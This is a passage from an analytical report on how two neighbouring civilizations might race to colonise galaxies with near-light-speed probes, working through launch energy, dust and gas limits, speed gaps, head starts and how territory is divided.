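The scheme assumes that somebody supplies power and replaces worn-out hardware, but a probe coasting between galaxies is mostly inert. If it powered up only once a year to check its memory, five copies of the data would still allow about 13 errors per petabyte over a billion years. Seven copies would bring the chance of any error below one in a million. Ageing parts are a harder problem, because a majority vote among the copies can't correct errors if they all degrade together. Radiation would probably also be worse for a ship near the speed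 of light than for a computer on Earth. Sending several probes to each target would help with both problems.

Small failures would not ruin the plan. Suppose one settlement in a thousand lost its purpose in each generation. After the 50 stops that Sandberg allows on the way to the edge of the reachable universe, about 5 percent of settlements would have lost it. After only two generations, the figure would be 0.2 percent. These settlements would exceed that share only if they spread faster than the rest, and a missing gigabyte hardly makes them faster. To spread faster, they would have to use up resources that the others save.

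Pure expanders also have reason to prevent errors. Finnveden compares random errors to cancer, which rarely helps an animal. Such errors may be more likely to split a civilization into squabbling factions than to make it more competitive. Hanson suggests that an intense race could favour long "threads" of colonists who cooperate with their own kin, keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. A lineage whose members kept changing their goals would have trouble cooperating in this way.

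Error correction keeps a file the same, including any mistakes the founders put in it. If they misunderstood happiness, the colonies will carry out that mistake on billions of worlds. Error correction also doesn't stop colonists who change their minds from rewriting their instructions. Some of those changes would be improvements, so a civilization might not want to prevent them all.

An honest mistake in reasoning may be the hardest case. A reader of *AGI and lock-in* imagined a civilization devoted to happiness in which an AI discovers a convincing argument for a design that produces twice as much happiness per unit of resources. The argument is wrong, but every mind in that civilization shares the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing. The copies would all vote for the new design, and the civilization would fill its galaxies with something it never wanted.

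Finnveden replied that a civilization could rerun its thinking under many different conditions and have many different minds review it. It could also keep all its AIs from doing anything that looks like ethics or philosophy, though he thought this seemed like a bad idea. A pure expander has less to worry about, since it is much easier to tell whether you have claimed a galaxy than whether the people in it are flourishing.

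### Where copying stops

Even if a value-pursuing civilization preserves its purpose perfectly, it cannot copy everything a pure expander does. A pure expander would burn a galaxy for a slight gain in speed, but a value-pursuing civilization will do so only if the gain brings it more than it burned.

Let b be the resources it burns and R(b) the resources it expects to secure elsewhere by burning them. Burning leaves it better off by R(b) − b. If each further unit burned secures less than the one before, this is largest where

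$$R'(b) = 1$$

It should burn one more unit only if it expects that unit to secure more than one unit elsewhere. The pure expander keeps burning until R′(b) = 0, when another unit would secure nothing more.

Suppose that burning one galaxy secures 30 others, burning a second secures 6 more, a third 1.5, a fourth 0.4 and a fifth 0.1. The value-pursuing civilization burns only three, because burning a fourth would secure less than one galaxy. It gains 37.5, which leaves it 34.5 better off. The pure expander cares only about how much it claims, so it burns all five and gains 38. It claims half a galaxy more but has 1.5 fewer left to use. The value-pursuing civilization followed the same rule in the previous section's contest, where it stopped after burning about 0.10 of all resources because a further 0.01 would have won it slightly less than 0.01.

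The rule permits more burning than it may seem to. A value-pursuing civilization should take apart a whole solar system to build a rocket with a one in ten trillion chance of reaching the frontier, if success would secure more than ten trillion solar systems, or about a hundred large galaxies. Early in the race, when a small lead might decide who gets thousands of galaxies, it could behave almost identically to a pure expander. It would then lose little territory, but it might burn a great deal.

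The break-even point also depends on who would get the territory otherwise. If the pure expander would fill a galaxy with suffering, preventing that has value beyond gaining the galaxy. A civilization that considered a galaxy of suffering half as bad as a happy galaxy is good would count each galaxy it took from the rival as 1.5, and would burn up to 1.5 galaxies' worth of resources to take one. If it partly shared the rival's aims, it should stop burning resources for territory earlier.

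Past the break-even point, the pure expander gains less than one unit of territory for each unit it burns. So if both sides burn equally up to that point and only the pure expander continues, the extra territory it takes is smaller than the extra amount it burns. This is a weak limit, because a pure expander has no other use for what it owns. It could use whole clusters of galaxies behind the frontier for gains of one part in a trillion, as long as there was territory left to claim.

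Burning energy to expand faster gains a civilization less as space fills up, and in the last galaxies a value-pursuing civilization would have no reason to burn anything. Before that, the outcome depends on how quickly the benefit of burning more energy shrinks. If a probe launched with a galaxy's worth of energy arrives only a few days before one launched with an hour of sunlight, the pure expander will take very little from its neighbour, however much it burns.

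## What extra speed costs near the speed of light

A civilization can always make a probe faster by putting more energy into it, but near the speed of light, c, the same extra energy adds less and less speed. The energy needed depends on the Lorentz factor, γ (gamma), which for a probe moving at speed v equals 1/√(1 − v²/c²). It is 1 at rest, 2 at 87 percent of the speed of light and 10 at 99.5 percent. A probe of mass m has a total energy of γmc². It has mc² of that at rest, so the launch must supply the other (γ − 1)mc². Launching a probe to a γ of 10 therefore takes nine times as much energy as launching it to a γ of 2, but makes it only about 15 percent faster.

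Sandberg uses this to work out what a civilization gets for burning its resources. Suppose it owns a stock of mass R, builds probes out of a fraction f of the stock, and converts the rest into launch energy without losses. The probes have a total mass of fR, so launching them takes (γ − 1)fRc². The energy available is (1 − f)Rc². Setting the two equal gives

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{f}, \qquad v = c\sqrt{1-f^2}$$

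| Share of the stock burned | Share left as probes (f) | Lorentz factor | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.866c |
| 90% | 0.1 | 10 | 0.995c |
| 99% | 0.01 | 100 | 0.99995c |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.9999995c |

Burning 99 percent of the stock instead of 90 percent adds about half a percent to the speed and leaves a tenth as much mass for probes. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds about 0.005 percent to the speed and again cuts the mass left for probes to a tenth.

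### Stopping at the other end

To stop at its destination, a rocket throws fuel forwards, and until it uses that fuel it has to slow the fuel down too, so the required mass rises steeply with speed. An ideal rocket would turn all its fuel into light and shine it straight ahead. For such a rocket, Sandberg's formula is

$$m_{\text{probe}} = m_{\text{payload}} \cdot e^{\tanh^{-1}(v/c)}$$

The probe must leave home with 3.7 times the mass of its payload at a γ of 2, 5.8 times at 3, and 19.9 times at 10. At high speeds the multiple is close to 2γ.

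The launcher has to accelerate all that fuel as well. If E is the total energy that goes into one probe, including the mass of the probe and its fuel, the formulas for launching and braking combine into

$$1 - \frac{v}{c} = \frac{m_{\text{payload}}\,c^2}{E}$$

The left side is the gap between the probe's speed and the speed of light, as a fraction of the speed of light. Halving the gap doubles the energy required. Landing one kilogram takes 100 kilograms of mass-energy at 0.99c and 1,000 kilograms at 0.999c.

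Real rockets would do worse. Semyonov (2020), in *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight*, notes that the gamma rays from annihilating electrons and positrons have wavelengths shorter than the spacing between atoms, so no known material would reflect them into a beam. Armstrong and Sandberg assume less efficient engines and calculate the launch mass of a probe delivering their 30-gram replicator. A probe launched at 0.99c would weigh 3.2 kilograms with an antimatter rocket, 1.3 billion tons with a fusion rocket (as much as an asteroid about a kilometre wide), and more than Jupiter with a fission rocket. At 0.5c, the fission version would weigh only 31 tons.

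A probe might not need most of this fuel if it braked with a magnetic sail against the target galaxy's magnetic field. Armstrong and Sandberg leave such devices out to keep their assumptions conservative.

Cosmic expansion also brakes a coasting probe, gradually slowing it relative to the galaxies around it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a probe launched at 0.99c can eventually get about 13.3 billion light-years away, while Sandberg later put the limit for light at about 15.4 billion. A probe launched 1 percent slower than light therefore has a 13 percent shorter range. A higher γ delays this slowing, so for probes that coast all the way, the speeds in the table understate the benefit of the extra energy.

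Probes can recover most of the loss by stopping to relaunch. The gain shrinks at higher speeds. Sandberg reports that a stop every billion years extends the range of a 0.5c probe by 86 percent and that of a 0.8c probe by 60 percent. Each relaunch takes little energy because it accelerates only one probe, or enough spares for one to arrive.

### The bill for launching to every galaxy

The table of speeds assumes that a civilization puts its whole stock into probes and launch energy. But the probes could be so small that even very fast ones would use almost none of that stock. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the energy for four designs, each with a 30-gram replicator. They assume that collectors around the sun turn a third of its light into usable energy and that the launcher wastes half of that energy.

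| Rocket for braking | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies within range | Probes per galaxy | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tons | 0.5c | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tons | 0.8c | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 0.99c | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 1 kg | 0.99c | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The probes without a rocket would rely on cosmic expansion to slow them down, which works only for the most distant galaxies. The count is lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because it covers only bright galaxies.

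The six hours in the paper's title is the figure for the fusion design, which is slower than the antimatter one but needs much heavier probes. Six hours of sunlight is about seven parts in a hundred trillion of the light the sun gives off in ten billion years. With Freitas's 500-ton replicator, the launches would need the energy of about 750 to 11,400 years of sunlight, depending on the rocket.

With the same antimatter rocket, targets and number of probes, raising γ from 7 to 100 would take about three months of the sun's output, and raising it to 1,000 would take about 150 years of that output. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the energy needed by nearly 600 but adds only 0.005 percent to the speed. Even so, 150 years of one star's output is a negligible part of what either neighbour will eventually own.

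Sandberg similarly estimates that at a γ of 3.7, the mass-energy of one solar system is enough to send thousands of tons of probes to every star in the reachable universe. A civilization that needs more energy can settle the surrounding stars first, and the radius of the region it must harvest grows only as the cube root of γ. Going from a γ of 2 to a γ of 100 million would take a region about 464 times wider.

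A civilization without rivals could save more of its stock. Sandberg considers one that wants to finish settling the whole sphere as early as possible. It would send slower probes to nearer places so that all the probes arrive at the same time. Few probes would then need a high γ, and burning 73 percent of the stock would bring the outermost ones arbitrarily close to the speed of light. This would be a mistake in a race, because a rival could easily overtake the slow probes heading for nearby galaxies.

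### Dust, gas and a common top speed

If energy is this cheap, both neighbours can afford to go very fast, and the limit on speed comes from damage on the way.

At 0.99c, a dust grain weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can repair the damage from anything smaller, that anything larger destroys it, and that it can fold itself down to a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. To expect one survivor, a civilization has to launch

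$$N = e^{\sigma L \rho}$$

probes, where σ is the cross-section, L the distance and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. Their figures give 31 probes per galaxy, which they round up to 40.

The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of dust. With ten times as many dangerous grains, 31 probes per galaxy becomes 31 to the tenth power, or roughly 700 trillion. Launching them all would take nearly five billion years of the sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design, and say that a tenfold increase in large dust would make it hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

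Heavier probes can survive bigger impacts. Sandberg assumes that a probe survives if the grain carries less energy than it would take to break all the chemical bonds in the probe, about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. The highest safe Lorentz factor is then

$$\gamma_{\text{lim}} = 1 + \frac{k\,m}{m_{\text{dust}}\,c^2}$$

where k is that energy per kilogram and m is the mass of the probe. If the probe has to survive a grain of 2.5 micrograms, a 30-gram probe can't go faster than about 0.13c. A probe of 3.4 kilograms could reach a γ of 2, and one of 340 kilograms a γ of 100. So a richer civilization could buy a higher dust limit by building heavier probes.

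Gas is a more constant problem. *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft* (Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman, 2022) describes the thin gas between the stars, as seen from the probe, as a beam of charged particles that all have nearly the same energy. When the shield stops these particles, they give off further radiation inside it. Sandberg calculates that the beam delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre at a γ of 2, over thirty times as much as sunlight above the Earth's atmosphere, and 150 kilowatts per square metre at a γ of 3. A cube one metre across would reach 1,800 K, about the melting point of iron, at a γ of 12. A rod of the same length with a front of one square centimetre could reach a γ of 96 before it got that hot, because its sides are large compared with its front and radiate heat away.

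These figures are for gas inside a galaxy. The gas between galaxies is on average more than a million times thinner, so by the same formula a probe there could reach a γ over a thousand times higher before getting as hot. The worst parts of the trip are therefore leaving the home galaxy and entering the next one. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching from staging points some ten thousand light-years outside the Milky Way, which would help with leaving.

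The best-studied speeds are much lower. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) calculates the damage at speeds between 0.05c and 0.5c. The work was prompted by Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send gram-sized craft to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c. At that speed, the paper found, dust could erode about half a millimetre of the surface, and gas could damage quartz to a depth of about a tenth of a millimetre. Surface damage from gas fell as speed rose, because faster atoms lose less energy per millimetre and go deeper. It isn't clear how far these results can be extrapolated to higher speeds. At a γ of 10, each proton in the gas hits with over 400 times the energy it has at 0.2c, enough to break up atomic nuclei and create new particles.

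Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) are the most cautious about travel inside a galaxy. In *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, they put the safe limit at a γ of 1.3, roughly two thirds of the speed of light, because above that speed collisions between protons start to produce particles called pions. For intergalactic space, they assume that advanced technology can deal with most hazards. They think it is least likely to overcome the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang. At a γ of about 100 million, the radiation's photons hit the hull with enough energy to create electron-positron pairs, and drag becomes severe.

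A launch that used almost none of its builder's energy would still run into limits of this kind. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) proposes using the energy of pulsars, which are fast-spinning collapsed stars, to accelerate electrically charged probes smaller than a millimetre. But a probe with too much charge tears itself apart, and the highest γ in the calculation is about 25. Dust would also be a serious threat to such small probes. On Sandberg's figures, a diamond bead a fifth of a millimetre across would hit a typical interstellar grain about once every half light-year. At a γ of 25, that grain has some 2,000 times the energy needed to break every bond in the bead, though it might pass through without delivering all of it.

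| What sets the limit | Lorentz factor | Gap below the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Pion production in interstellar gas | 1.3 | about a third |
| Heating of a one-metre cube in interstellar gas | 12 | 0.3% |
| Charge on a tiny probe launched by a pulsar | 25 | 0.08% |
| Heating of a one-metre rod in interstellar gas | 96 | 0.005% |
| Pair creation by background radiation | 100 million | 5 parts in 10¹⁷ |

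The estimates of γ differ by a factor of nearly a hundred million, but the corresponding speeds differ much less. Every limit except the lowest is within half a percent of the speed of light.

For the two neighbours, the limit itself matters less than whether more resources can raise it. They fly through the same gas and dust, and mature technology gives them the same materials. If nothing made of atoms can survive above a γ of 12, the pure expander's probes will travel no faster than its neighbour's, even if it burns whole galaxies to launch them. But using thicker shields, making probes narrower or sending more of them could each raise the limit.

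In a simple model by Sandberg, a probe's risk of failure per light-year rises with γ. If that risk is proportional to γ, and at a γ of 5 a civilization has to send 10 probes for one to arrive, then it has to send 100 at a γ of 10, 10,000 at 20, and 100 million at 40. Every doubling of γ squares the number. The number of probes rises so fast that a rival with a thousand times the resources would get only slightly further, though the model sets no strict limit. Sandberg adds that putting real numbers into the model would require a fairly specific probe design and a good description of what the probe flies through.

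### Two groups race for the same galaxies

Sandberg also analyses a race between two groups that start at the same place and time, one of them richer. The richer group sends a probe of equal mass to every target the poorer group has chosen and uses its extra resources to make its probes faster, so it reaches each target first.

Suppose there are ten equally good galaxies, each probe weighs one unit, and the groups own 100 and 80 units of mass-energy. If each group spreads its resources evenly, the richer one launches its probes at a γ of 10 and the poorer one at a γ of 8. Over a million light-years, the richer group's probes arrive about 2,900 years earlier.

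The poorer group can try sending fewer, faster probes. If it gives up five of the ten galaxies, it can launch at the other five with a γ of 16 and win them, provided the richer group doesn't find out. If the richer group does find out, it can outrun those probes with about 81 units and use the remaining 19 to send probes at a γ of nearly 4 to the five galaxies the poorer group gave up. Nobody else is going to those five, so the richer group takes all ten. Sandberg therefore expects secrecy and random choice of targets to be important.

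Holding back resources for happy lives has the same effect in this race as being poorer. If both neighbours own 100 units and the happy civilization keeps 10 at home, its probes fly at a γ of 9 and the pure expander's at a γ of 10. The happy civilization then reaches every galaxy later than the expander would, by about 1,200 years for every million light-years travelled.

A top speed shared by all probes changes the result. Suppose no probe can survive above a γ of 5. Sending ten probes at that speed takes 50 units, so the happy civilization can keep half of its stock and still tie everywhere.

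Sandberg describes another way the pure expander could use its spare 50 units, which is to send more probes. When both sides are at the speed limit, each extra probe is another chance to arrive first. If the pure expander sent 20 probes to its neighbour's 10, and small random delays decided which one landed first, it would win two thirds of the galaxies. It could also send probes that would probably fail, in case the rival's failed too. A richer group could use its surplus to take the safe targets and leave the risky ones to the poorer group.

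Sandberg thinks the only good reasons to send enormous numbers of probes are this lottery and the need for at least one to survive the journey. Unlike speed, the number of probes has no physical limit. In the first wave, though, the happy civilization can match its rival probe for probe, because doing so would use up only a few star systems at home in exchange for galaxies.

### Gathering resources on the way

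A group can make up for a poor start by settling nearby first. Sandberg's example is a race to a destination 200 light-years away. One group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and gets there in 240 years at 0.83c. The other has so few resources that it could reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. Instead, it spreads through the neighbouring stars for about a dozen years, pools the resources it gathers, and then launches at close to the speed of light. It arrives after 214 years. It can win only if it gathers for between 7 and 40 years, since it would be too slow with less time and leave too late with more.

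Sandberg notes that the richer group made a mistake here, because it could have claimed the nearby stars before launching. The example also assumes that the second group can use new resources immediately. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate that putting them to use takes about 40 years, and with that delay the second group would lose this race. Over intergalactic distances, 40 years hardly matters, so both neighbours would probably gather nearby resources before launching at anything distant.

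Waiting is worthwhile whenever the extra speed saves more time than the wait costs. With distance L in light-years and speeds as fractions of c, a probe that leaves d years later wins if

$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1} - \frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d$$

Over a billion light-years, going faster by a billionth of the speed of light is worth a wait of one year.

The same rule limits how much anyone can gain by burning galaxies along the way. Ignoring cosmic expansion, suppose that the first probes travel within a hundred-millionth of the speed of light, and that a colony halfway out considers burning its galaxy to overtake them on the last five billion light-years. Even light would gain only 50 years on them, and the colony would need most of that time to collect the energy. If the first probes travel at 0.995c, the possible gain is 25 million years, and burning the galaxy could be well worth it unless 0.995c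 is also the top speed. Waste is therefore most likely when the first probes travel well below the speed that later launches with more energy can reach.

### If there are rivals elsewhere

The neighbours may also be racing against aliens who started far away. Sandberg supposes that expanding civilizations appear at random at some average rate, which sets a typical distance between them. Places much nearer than that are safe but contain little, while places much further away will probably have owners by the time a probe arrives. A civilization that knew the rate should aim most of its probes at places about that far away. If it didn't know the rate, it should spread them over all distances out to the edge of the reachable universe. If expanding civilizations are rare enough, it can ignore the others.

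A recent estimate suggests that fast expanders are rare. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models anything that copies itself and spreads outwards at a constant speed. If it spreads at nearly the speed of light, half of the universe would be full by now if more than about one in a billion galaxies had produced it. At a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold is one in a million. At ten times these rates, only about a thousandth of the universe would still be empty, assuming the expanders arise independently. Our neighbourhood seems unclaimed, so rates that high are unlikely. But a rate of one in a billion is compatible with what we see, and would mean some twenty fast expanders among Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies.

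This weakens the case for the neighbours agreeing to divide space between them and expand slowly, because they may lose the more distant galaxies to a civilization outside the agreement.

### When the first arrival takes everything

Near the speed of light, spending more energy on speed brings falling returns. *Relativistic Colonization* objects that small differences in speed add up over millions or billions of light-years, and they do. Over a billion light-years, a probe at 0.999c arrives nine million years before one at 0.99c, though it takes ten times as much energy if the probe brakes with an ideal rocket. Going from 0.999999c to 0.9999999c also takes ten times as much energy, but gains only 900 years.

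The second improvement saves one ten-thousandth as much time. But if the side whose probe lands first gets the whole galaxy, a lead of 900 years wins as much as a lead of nine million. Each side then has a reason to keep outspending the other until both reach the same top speed, random delays matter more than the lead, or a probe takes resources worth as much as the galaxy. Economists call this kind of contest an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get their bids back. In the standard version, two equal bidders together spend, on average, the full value of the prize. The neighbours couldn't spend nearly that much on their first launches, when they own only a few star systems, but colonies that already held whole galaxies could.

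## How a difference in speed becomes a difference in territory

A civilization with no rivals loses little by travelling slightly slower than it could. Its range shrinks, but nobody else takes the galaxies it can no longer reach. Sandberg reports how far probes can get at different speeds. Dividing a probe's range by light's range and cubing the result gives the share of the reachable universe that the probe can get to.

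| Speed | How the probe travels | Range (billion light-years) | Share of reachable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | One launch, then coasting | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| 0.5c | A stop every billion years | 7.5 | 12% |
| 0.5c | Constant re-acceleration | 7.7 | 12.5% |
| 0.8c | One launch, then coasting | 7.6 | 12% |
| 0.8c | Constant re-acceleration | 12.3 | 51% |
| c | Light | 15.4 | 100% |

A 0.5c probe that makes stops to regain its launch speed can reach about as much volume as a 0.8c probe that coasts all the way. Sandberg finds that stopping adds the most volume at speeds near 0.8c, where it raises the reachable share from an eighth to a half.

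For probes that hold their speed, range is proportional to speed, and the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of range. Going 1 percent slower therefore loses about 3 percent of the galaxies, and a lone civilization traveling at 0.9c could still reach 73 percent of those reachable at light speed. Coasting probes lose more from a lower launch speed. Leaving at 0.99c shortens their range by 13 percent, which puts over a third of the reachable galaxies beyond them.

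A rival makes slowness much more expensive, because it can take galaxies that the slower civilization would otherwise have reached.

### A race between two starting points

The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of saturation are this report's own. Suppose two civilizations start at the same moment from homes a distance D apart. The slower one's probes fly at (1 − e) times the speed of the other's, so an e of 0.01 means that they are 1 percent slower. Whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If the galaxy is s light-years from the slower civilization's home and f light-years from the faster one's, the slower civilization gets it when

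$$\frac{s}{1-e} < f$$

In the direction of its rival, the slower civilization wins just under half the distance between them. In the opposite direction it wins much more, because the rival has to travel D light-years further. The rival makes up e light-years for every light-year travelled, so it catches up at a distance of D/e. All the points whose distances from two fixed places have the same ratio lie on a sphere. The slower civilization's territory is therefore a ball, with a radius of

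$$r = \frac{(1-e)\,D}{1-(1-e)^2} \approx \frac{D}{2e}$$

Cosmic expansion doesn't change this ball if we measure it in comoving distance. The stretching of space slows both sides on the grid by the same factor and leaves the ratio of their speeds alone. It does end the race, at a horizon R that lies 15.4 billion light-years from home. If the ball is far larger than the horizon, its surface is almost flat where it passes between the two homes, and the civilizations split the reachable universe nearly evenly. If it is far smaller, the faster civilization surrounds the slower one and takes almost everything. The two radii are equal when

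$$e = \frac{D}{2R}$$

When the homes are close together compared with R, the overlap between the ball and the reachable universe has a simple formula. The territory that the slower civilization loses from its half, which is T in the account of competitive cost, is

$$T = \frac{3eR}{8D}$$

At a speed gap of e = D/2R, the slower civilization loses 19 percentage points and keeps 31 percent. At twice that gap, it keeps an eighth. Beyond that, the whole ball of territory it can claim lies inside the horizon, so each further doubling of e cuts its territory to an eighth of its previous size.

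| Distance between homes | Speed gap that costs 19 points | Speed gap that costs 1 point | Lorentz factor that caps the loss at 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 3 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion | 170,000 |
| 100,000 light-years (the width of the Milky Way) | 3 in a million | 2 in 10 million | 1,700 |
| 2.5 million light-years (the distance to Andromeda) | 8 in 100,000 | 4 in a million | 340 |
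| 1 billion light-years | 3% | 0.2% | 17 |

The last column shows how the speed of light limits what a rival can gain by flying faster. A probe with a large Lorentz factor γ falls short of light speed by a fraction of about 1/(2γ²). If that shortfall is smaller than the gap in the third column, no rival can take more than one point by flying faster, however much fuel it uses. For neighbours ten light-years apart, the required γ is far above the point at which a metre-sized probe overheats inside a galaxy, but far below the 100 million at which background radiation becomes a serious obstacle.

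### Which speed gaps matter

A value-pursuing civilization's probes need to carry instructions for later, which by the earlier estimate might make them a trillionth slower. If its neighbour starts ten light-years away, the slower civilization's territory is a ball over 300 times as wide as the reachable universe. Within the reachable universe, it therefore loses only about 0.06 percentage points compared with an even split, though that is still about 12 million of some 20 billion galaxies.

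A speed gap of one part in a billion would put the slower neighbour ten light-years behind over a distance of ten billion, and leave it with only about 3 percent of the reachable universe. But a probe that is a billionth heavier doesn't have to be a billionth slower. With the same launch energy, its speed falls by only 1/(γ(γ + 1)) of that proportion. At 0.99c, the drop in speed is about 57 times smaller than a billionth, and the civilization's share of the reachable universe falls by about one percentage point. The civilization could also avoid this loss by adding a billionth to the launch energy.

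Most of the speed limits in the previous section are within half a percent of the speed of light. A lone civilization expanding half a percent slower than light would lose about 1.5 percent of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. But if one of two neighbours were half a percent slower than the other, it would end up with a ball 2,000 light-years across, about a fiftieth of the width of the Milky Way, and its rival would take everything else. To divide the territory more evenly, neighbours need almost exactly the same speed, which they would have if some limit in the materials held both to the same maximum.

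Time spent at stops also slows a front. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, notes that a front's speed depends on both its spacecraft and the time it spends harvesting energy. Suppose both neighbours' probes stop every 330 million light-years, and one side takes a year longer at each stop. Their speeds then differ by three parts in a billion, and the slower side ends up with about a thousandth of the reachable universe.

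Direct flights, which the calculation assumes, avoid this problem. Armstrong and Sandberg support this assumption. They point out that a zigzag course would take longer, and that the furthest galaxies are as easy to reach as the nearest, apart from a longer wait between speeding up and slowing down. Two or three stages would be enough to settle every reachable star.

The calculation also assumes that each side holds a constant speed relative to the galaxies around it. This assumption suits a front that keeps refuelling. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, compare such a front to an aeroplane, whose engine and drag fix its speed relative to the air. Coasting probes slow down instead, and the slower one loses speed faster, so the true tolerance for them is stricter than the table suggests. Two other assumptions favour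 the faster side, namely that its probes can fly freely through space its rival has already settled and that they always arrive on schedule.

### What a head start is worth

A slower civilization can make up for its speed by leaving earlier. By the earlier rule for when a later, faster probe wins, a lead of h years over L light-years cancels out a gap of about

$$e = \frac{h}{L}$$

Over ten billion light-years, a one-year head start offsets a speed disadvantage of one part in ten billion. This still holds as the universe expands, because a lead of one light-year, measured in comoving distance, remains one light-year.

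The same reasoning gives the final division of territory. Depending on direction, the slower civilization's trip to a distant galaxy is anywhere from D light-years shorter than its rival's to D light-years longer, and on a distant sphere these differences are evenly spread. The average galaxy lies at three quarters of the horizon distance. For homes that are close together and small enough gaps and leads, the slower civilization's share is therefore

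$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{h - \tfrac{3}{4}eR}{2D}$$

If two civilizations expand at the same speed from homes ten light-years apart and one starts a year earlier, the split is 55 to 45. If it starts ten years earlier, it takes everything outside the rival's own system, because its first probes pass the rival's home before the rival has launched any.

A civilization without a rival would lose about three galaxies by waiting a year, because cosmic expansion would carry that many out of reach. With an equally fast neighbour ten light-years away, it would lose about a billion. The risk that a rival takes galaxies first is therefore a far stronger reason to hurry than the expansion of the universe.

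With a long enough head start, a slower group can also permanently outrun a faster one by settling beyond the faster group's horizon, as Sandberg notes. A group that leaves now and keeps up 0.95c can eventually get 14.6 billion light-years away. Light that leaves the same place a billion years later can only ever get about 14.4 billion light-years away, so a second group that leaves then can never reach the first group's outermost galaxies.

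### When chance decides who arrives first

Small differences in speed or starting time have such large effects in these results because every probe arrives exactly on schedule. If the difference between the two sides' arrival times at each galaxy instead varies randomly, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 years, these effects shrink. With a speed gap of three parts in ten billion, the slower side's probes arrive on average just under four years after the faster side's, but they still land first in 49.85 percent of cases. The slower side's loss falls from 19 points to about 0.15, and a one-year head start gains 0.04 points instead of 5.

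Noise therefore protects a civilization only if it is slightly slower than its rival. One that is half a percent slower would reach the average galaxy 58 million years after the rival, a delay that no plausible amount of luck would make up.

Nobody knows how much random delay to expect. Two probes that leave neighbouring homes for the same galaxy cross nearly the same space, so a cloud of gas that delays one may well delay the other. If each side sends many probes, luck matters less, because only the earliest arrival on each side counts. Long chains of stops also favour the faster side. Over 50 stops, independent random delays add up to about seven times the typical delay at one stop, while a steady lead grows to 50 times the lead gained at one stop.

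The size of a galaxy may protect the slower side more than noise does. If two probes land 50,000 light-years apart in the same galaxy and one lands four years earlier, the earlier side will have settled only the nearest stars when the later one begins. The two sides then race for the remaining stars and split the galaxy almost evenly. To take nearly all of it, the faster side would need a lead of tens of thousands of years. Over ten billion light-years, that lead requires a speed gap of a few parts in a million.

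The faster side could respond by aiming a probe at every star. Sandberg estimates that the mass-energy of a single solar system would be enough to do this across the whole reachable universe. Each star would then be a separate contest, which a side could win by arriving a few days earlier. A value-pursuing civilization that aimed only at galaxies could lose badly to a rival that aimed at stars, even if their probes were equally fast. It also has the resources to aim at every star, so it can avoid this loss by planning to do so before launch.

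### Why extra speed buys less as space fills up

The gain from burning resources for speed depends on how much unclaimed territory lies ahead. Suppose a civilization's front has covered a fraction u of the distance to the horizon and becomes slightly faster for the rest of the way. At each galaxy still ahead, the time it gains is proportional to the distance between that galaxy and the present front. Adding up the galaxies gives the territory it wins, as a fraction of what the same increase in speed would have won at the start:

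$$W(u) = 1 - \frac{4u}{3} + \frac{u^4}{3}$$

This is 35 percent halfway to the horizon, 11 percent at three quarters of the way, and 2 percent at nine tenths. It is zero at the horizon, because there is nothing left to reach.

For close neighbours, though, 2 percent can still be many galaxies. If their homes are ten light-years apart and arrivals are exactly on schedule, then at launch a speed advantage of one part in ten billion is worth nearly 6 percent of the reachable universe. At nine tenths of the way, it is still worth about 0.1 percent, or some 20 million galaxies. A value-pursuing civilization would burn a few million galaxies to get that advantage, so saturation alone doesn't end the race early.

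It does guarantee that something is left. A civilization that burned every galaxy it reached in the first nine-tenths of the distance, and none after that, would keep 27 percent of its holdings. It would probably keep far more, because a galaxy is worth burning only if probes launched from it can still arrive before those already on their way.

A pure expander might burn its last galaxies anyway. By then, burning them wouldn't harm its neighbour unless the expander could use the energy to attack.

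### Rivals that start far away

The reachable universe may also contain expanding civilizations that started billions of light-years from here. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, models them with equations that physicists use for bubbles of a new phase of matter, which form at random places and grow until they fill all of space. The share of space that is still unclaimed at time t is

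$$g(t) = e^{-\int_0^t f(t')\,V(t',t)\,dt'}$$

where f is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear in each unit of volume, and V is the volume that one born at time t′ would have reached by time t.

V grows as the cube of speed, so a type of civilization that expands ten times faster can be a thousand times rarer and still fill space at the same pace. In one of Olson's examples, civilizations that expand at 0.01c are 100,000 times more common than those that expand at 0.5c. By this rule, the two types would claim similar amounts of space in total, but a single fast civilization could cover 125,000 times as much as a slow one of the same age.

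Olson also compares a small advantage in speed with a small advantage in time. One type of civilization expands at 0.5c and takes 10 million years to put newly reached matter to use, while the other expands at 0.52c and takes 100 million years. Ignoring cosmic expansion, the faster type must expand about 1.2 billion light-years to make up for its longer delay. Civilizations that appear early have room to expand that far, so the faster strategy wins them more territory. Those that appear late run into their neighbours before reaching that distance and do better with the shorter delay.

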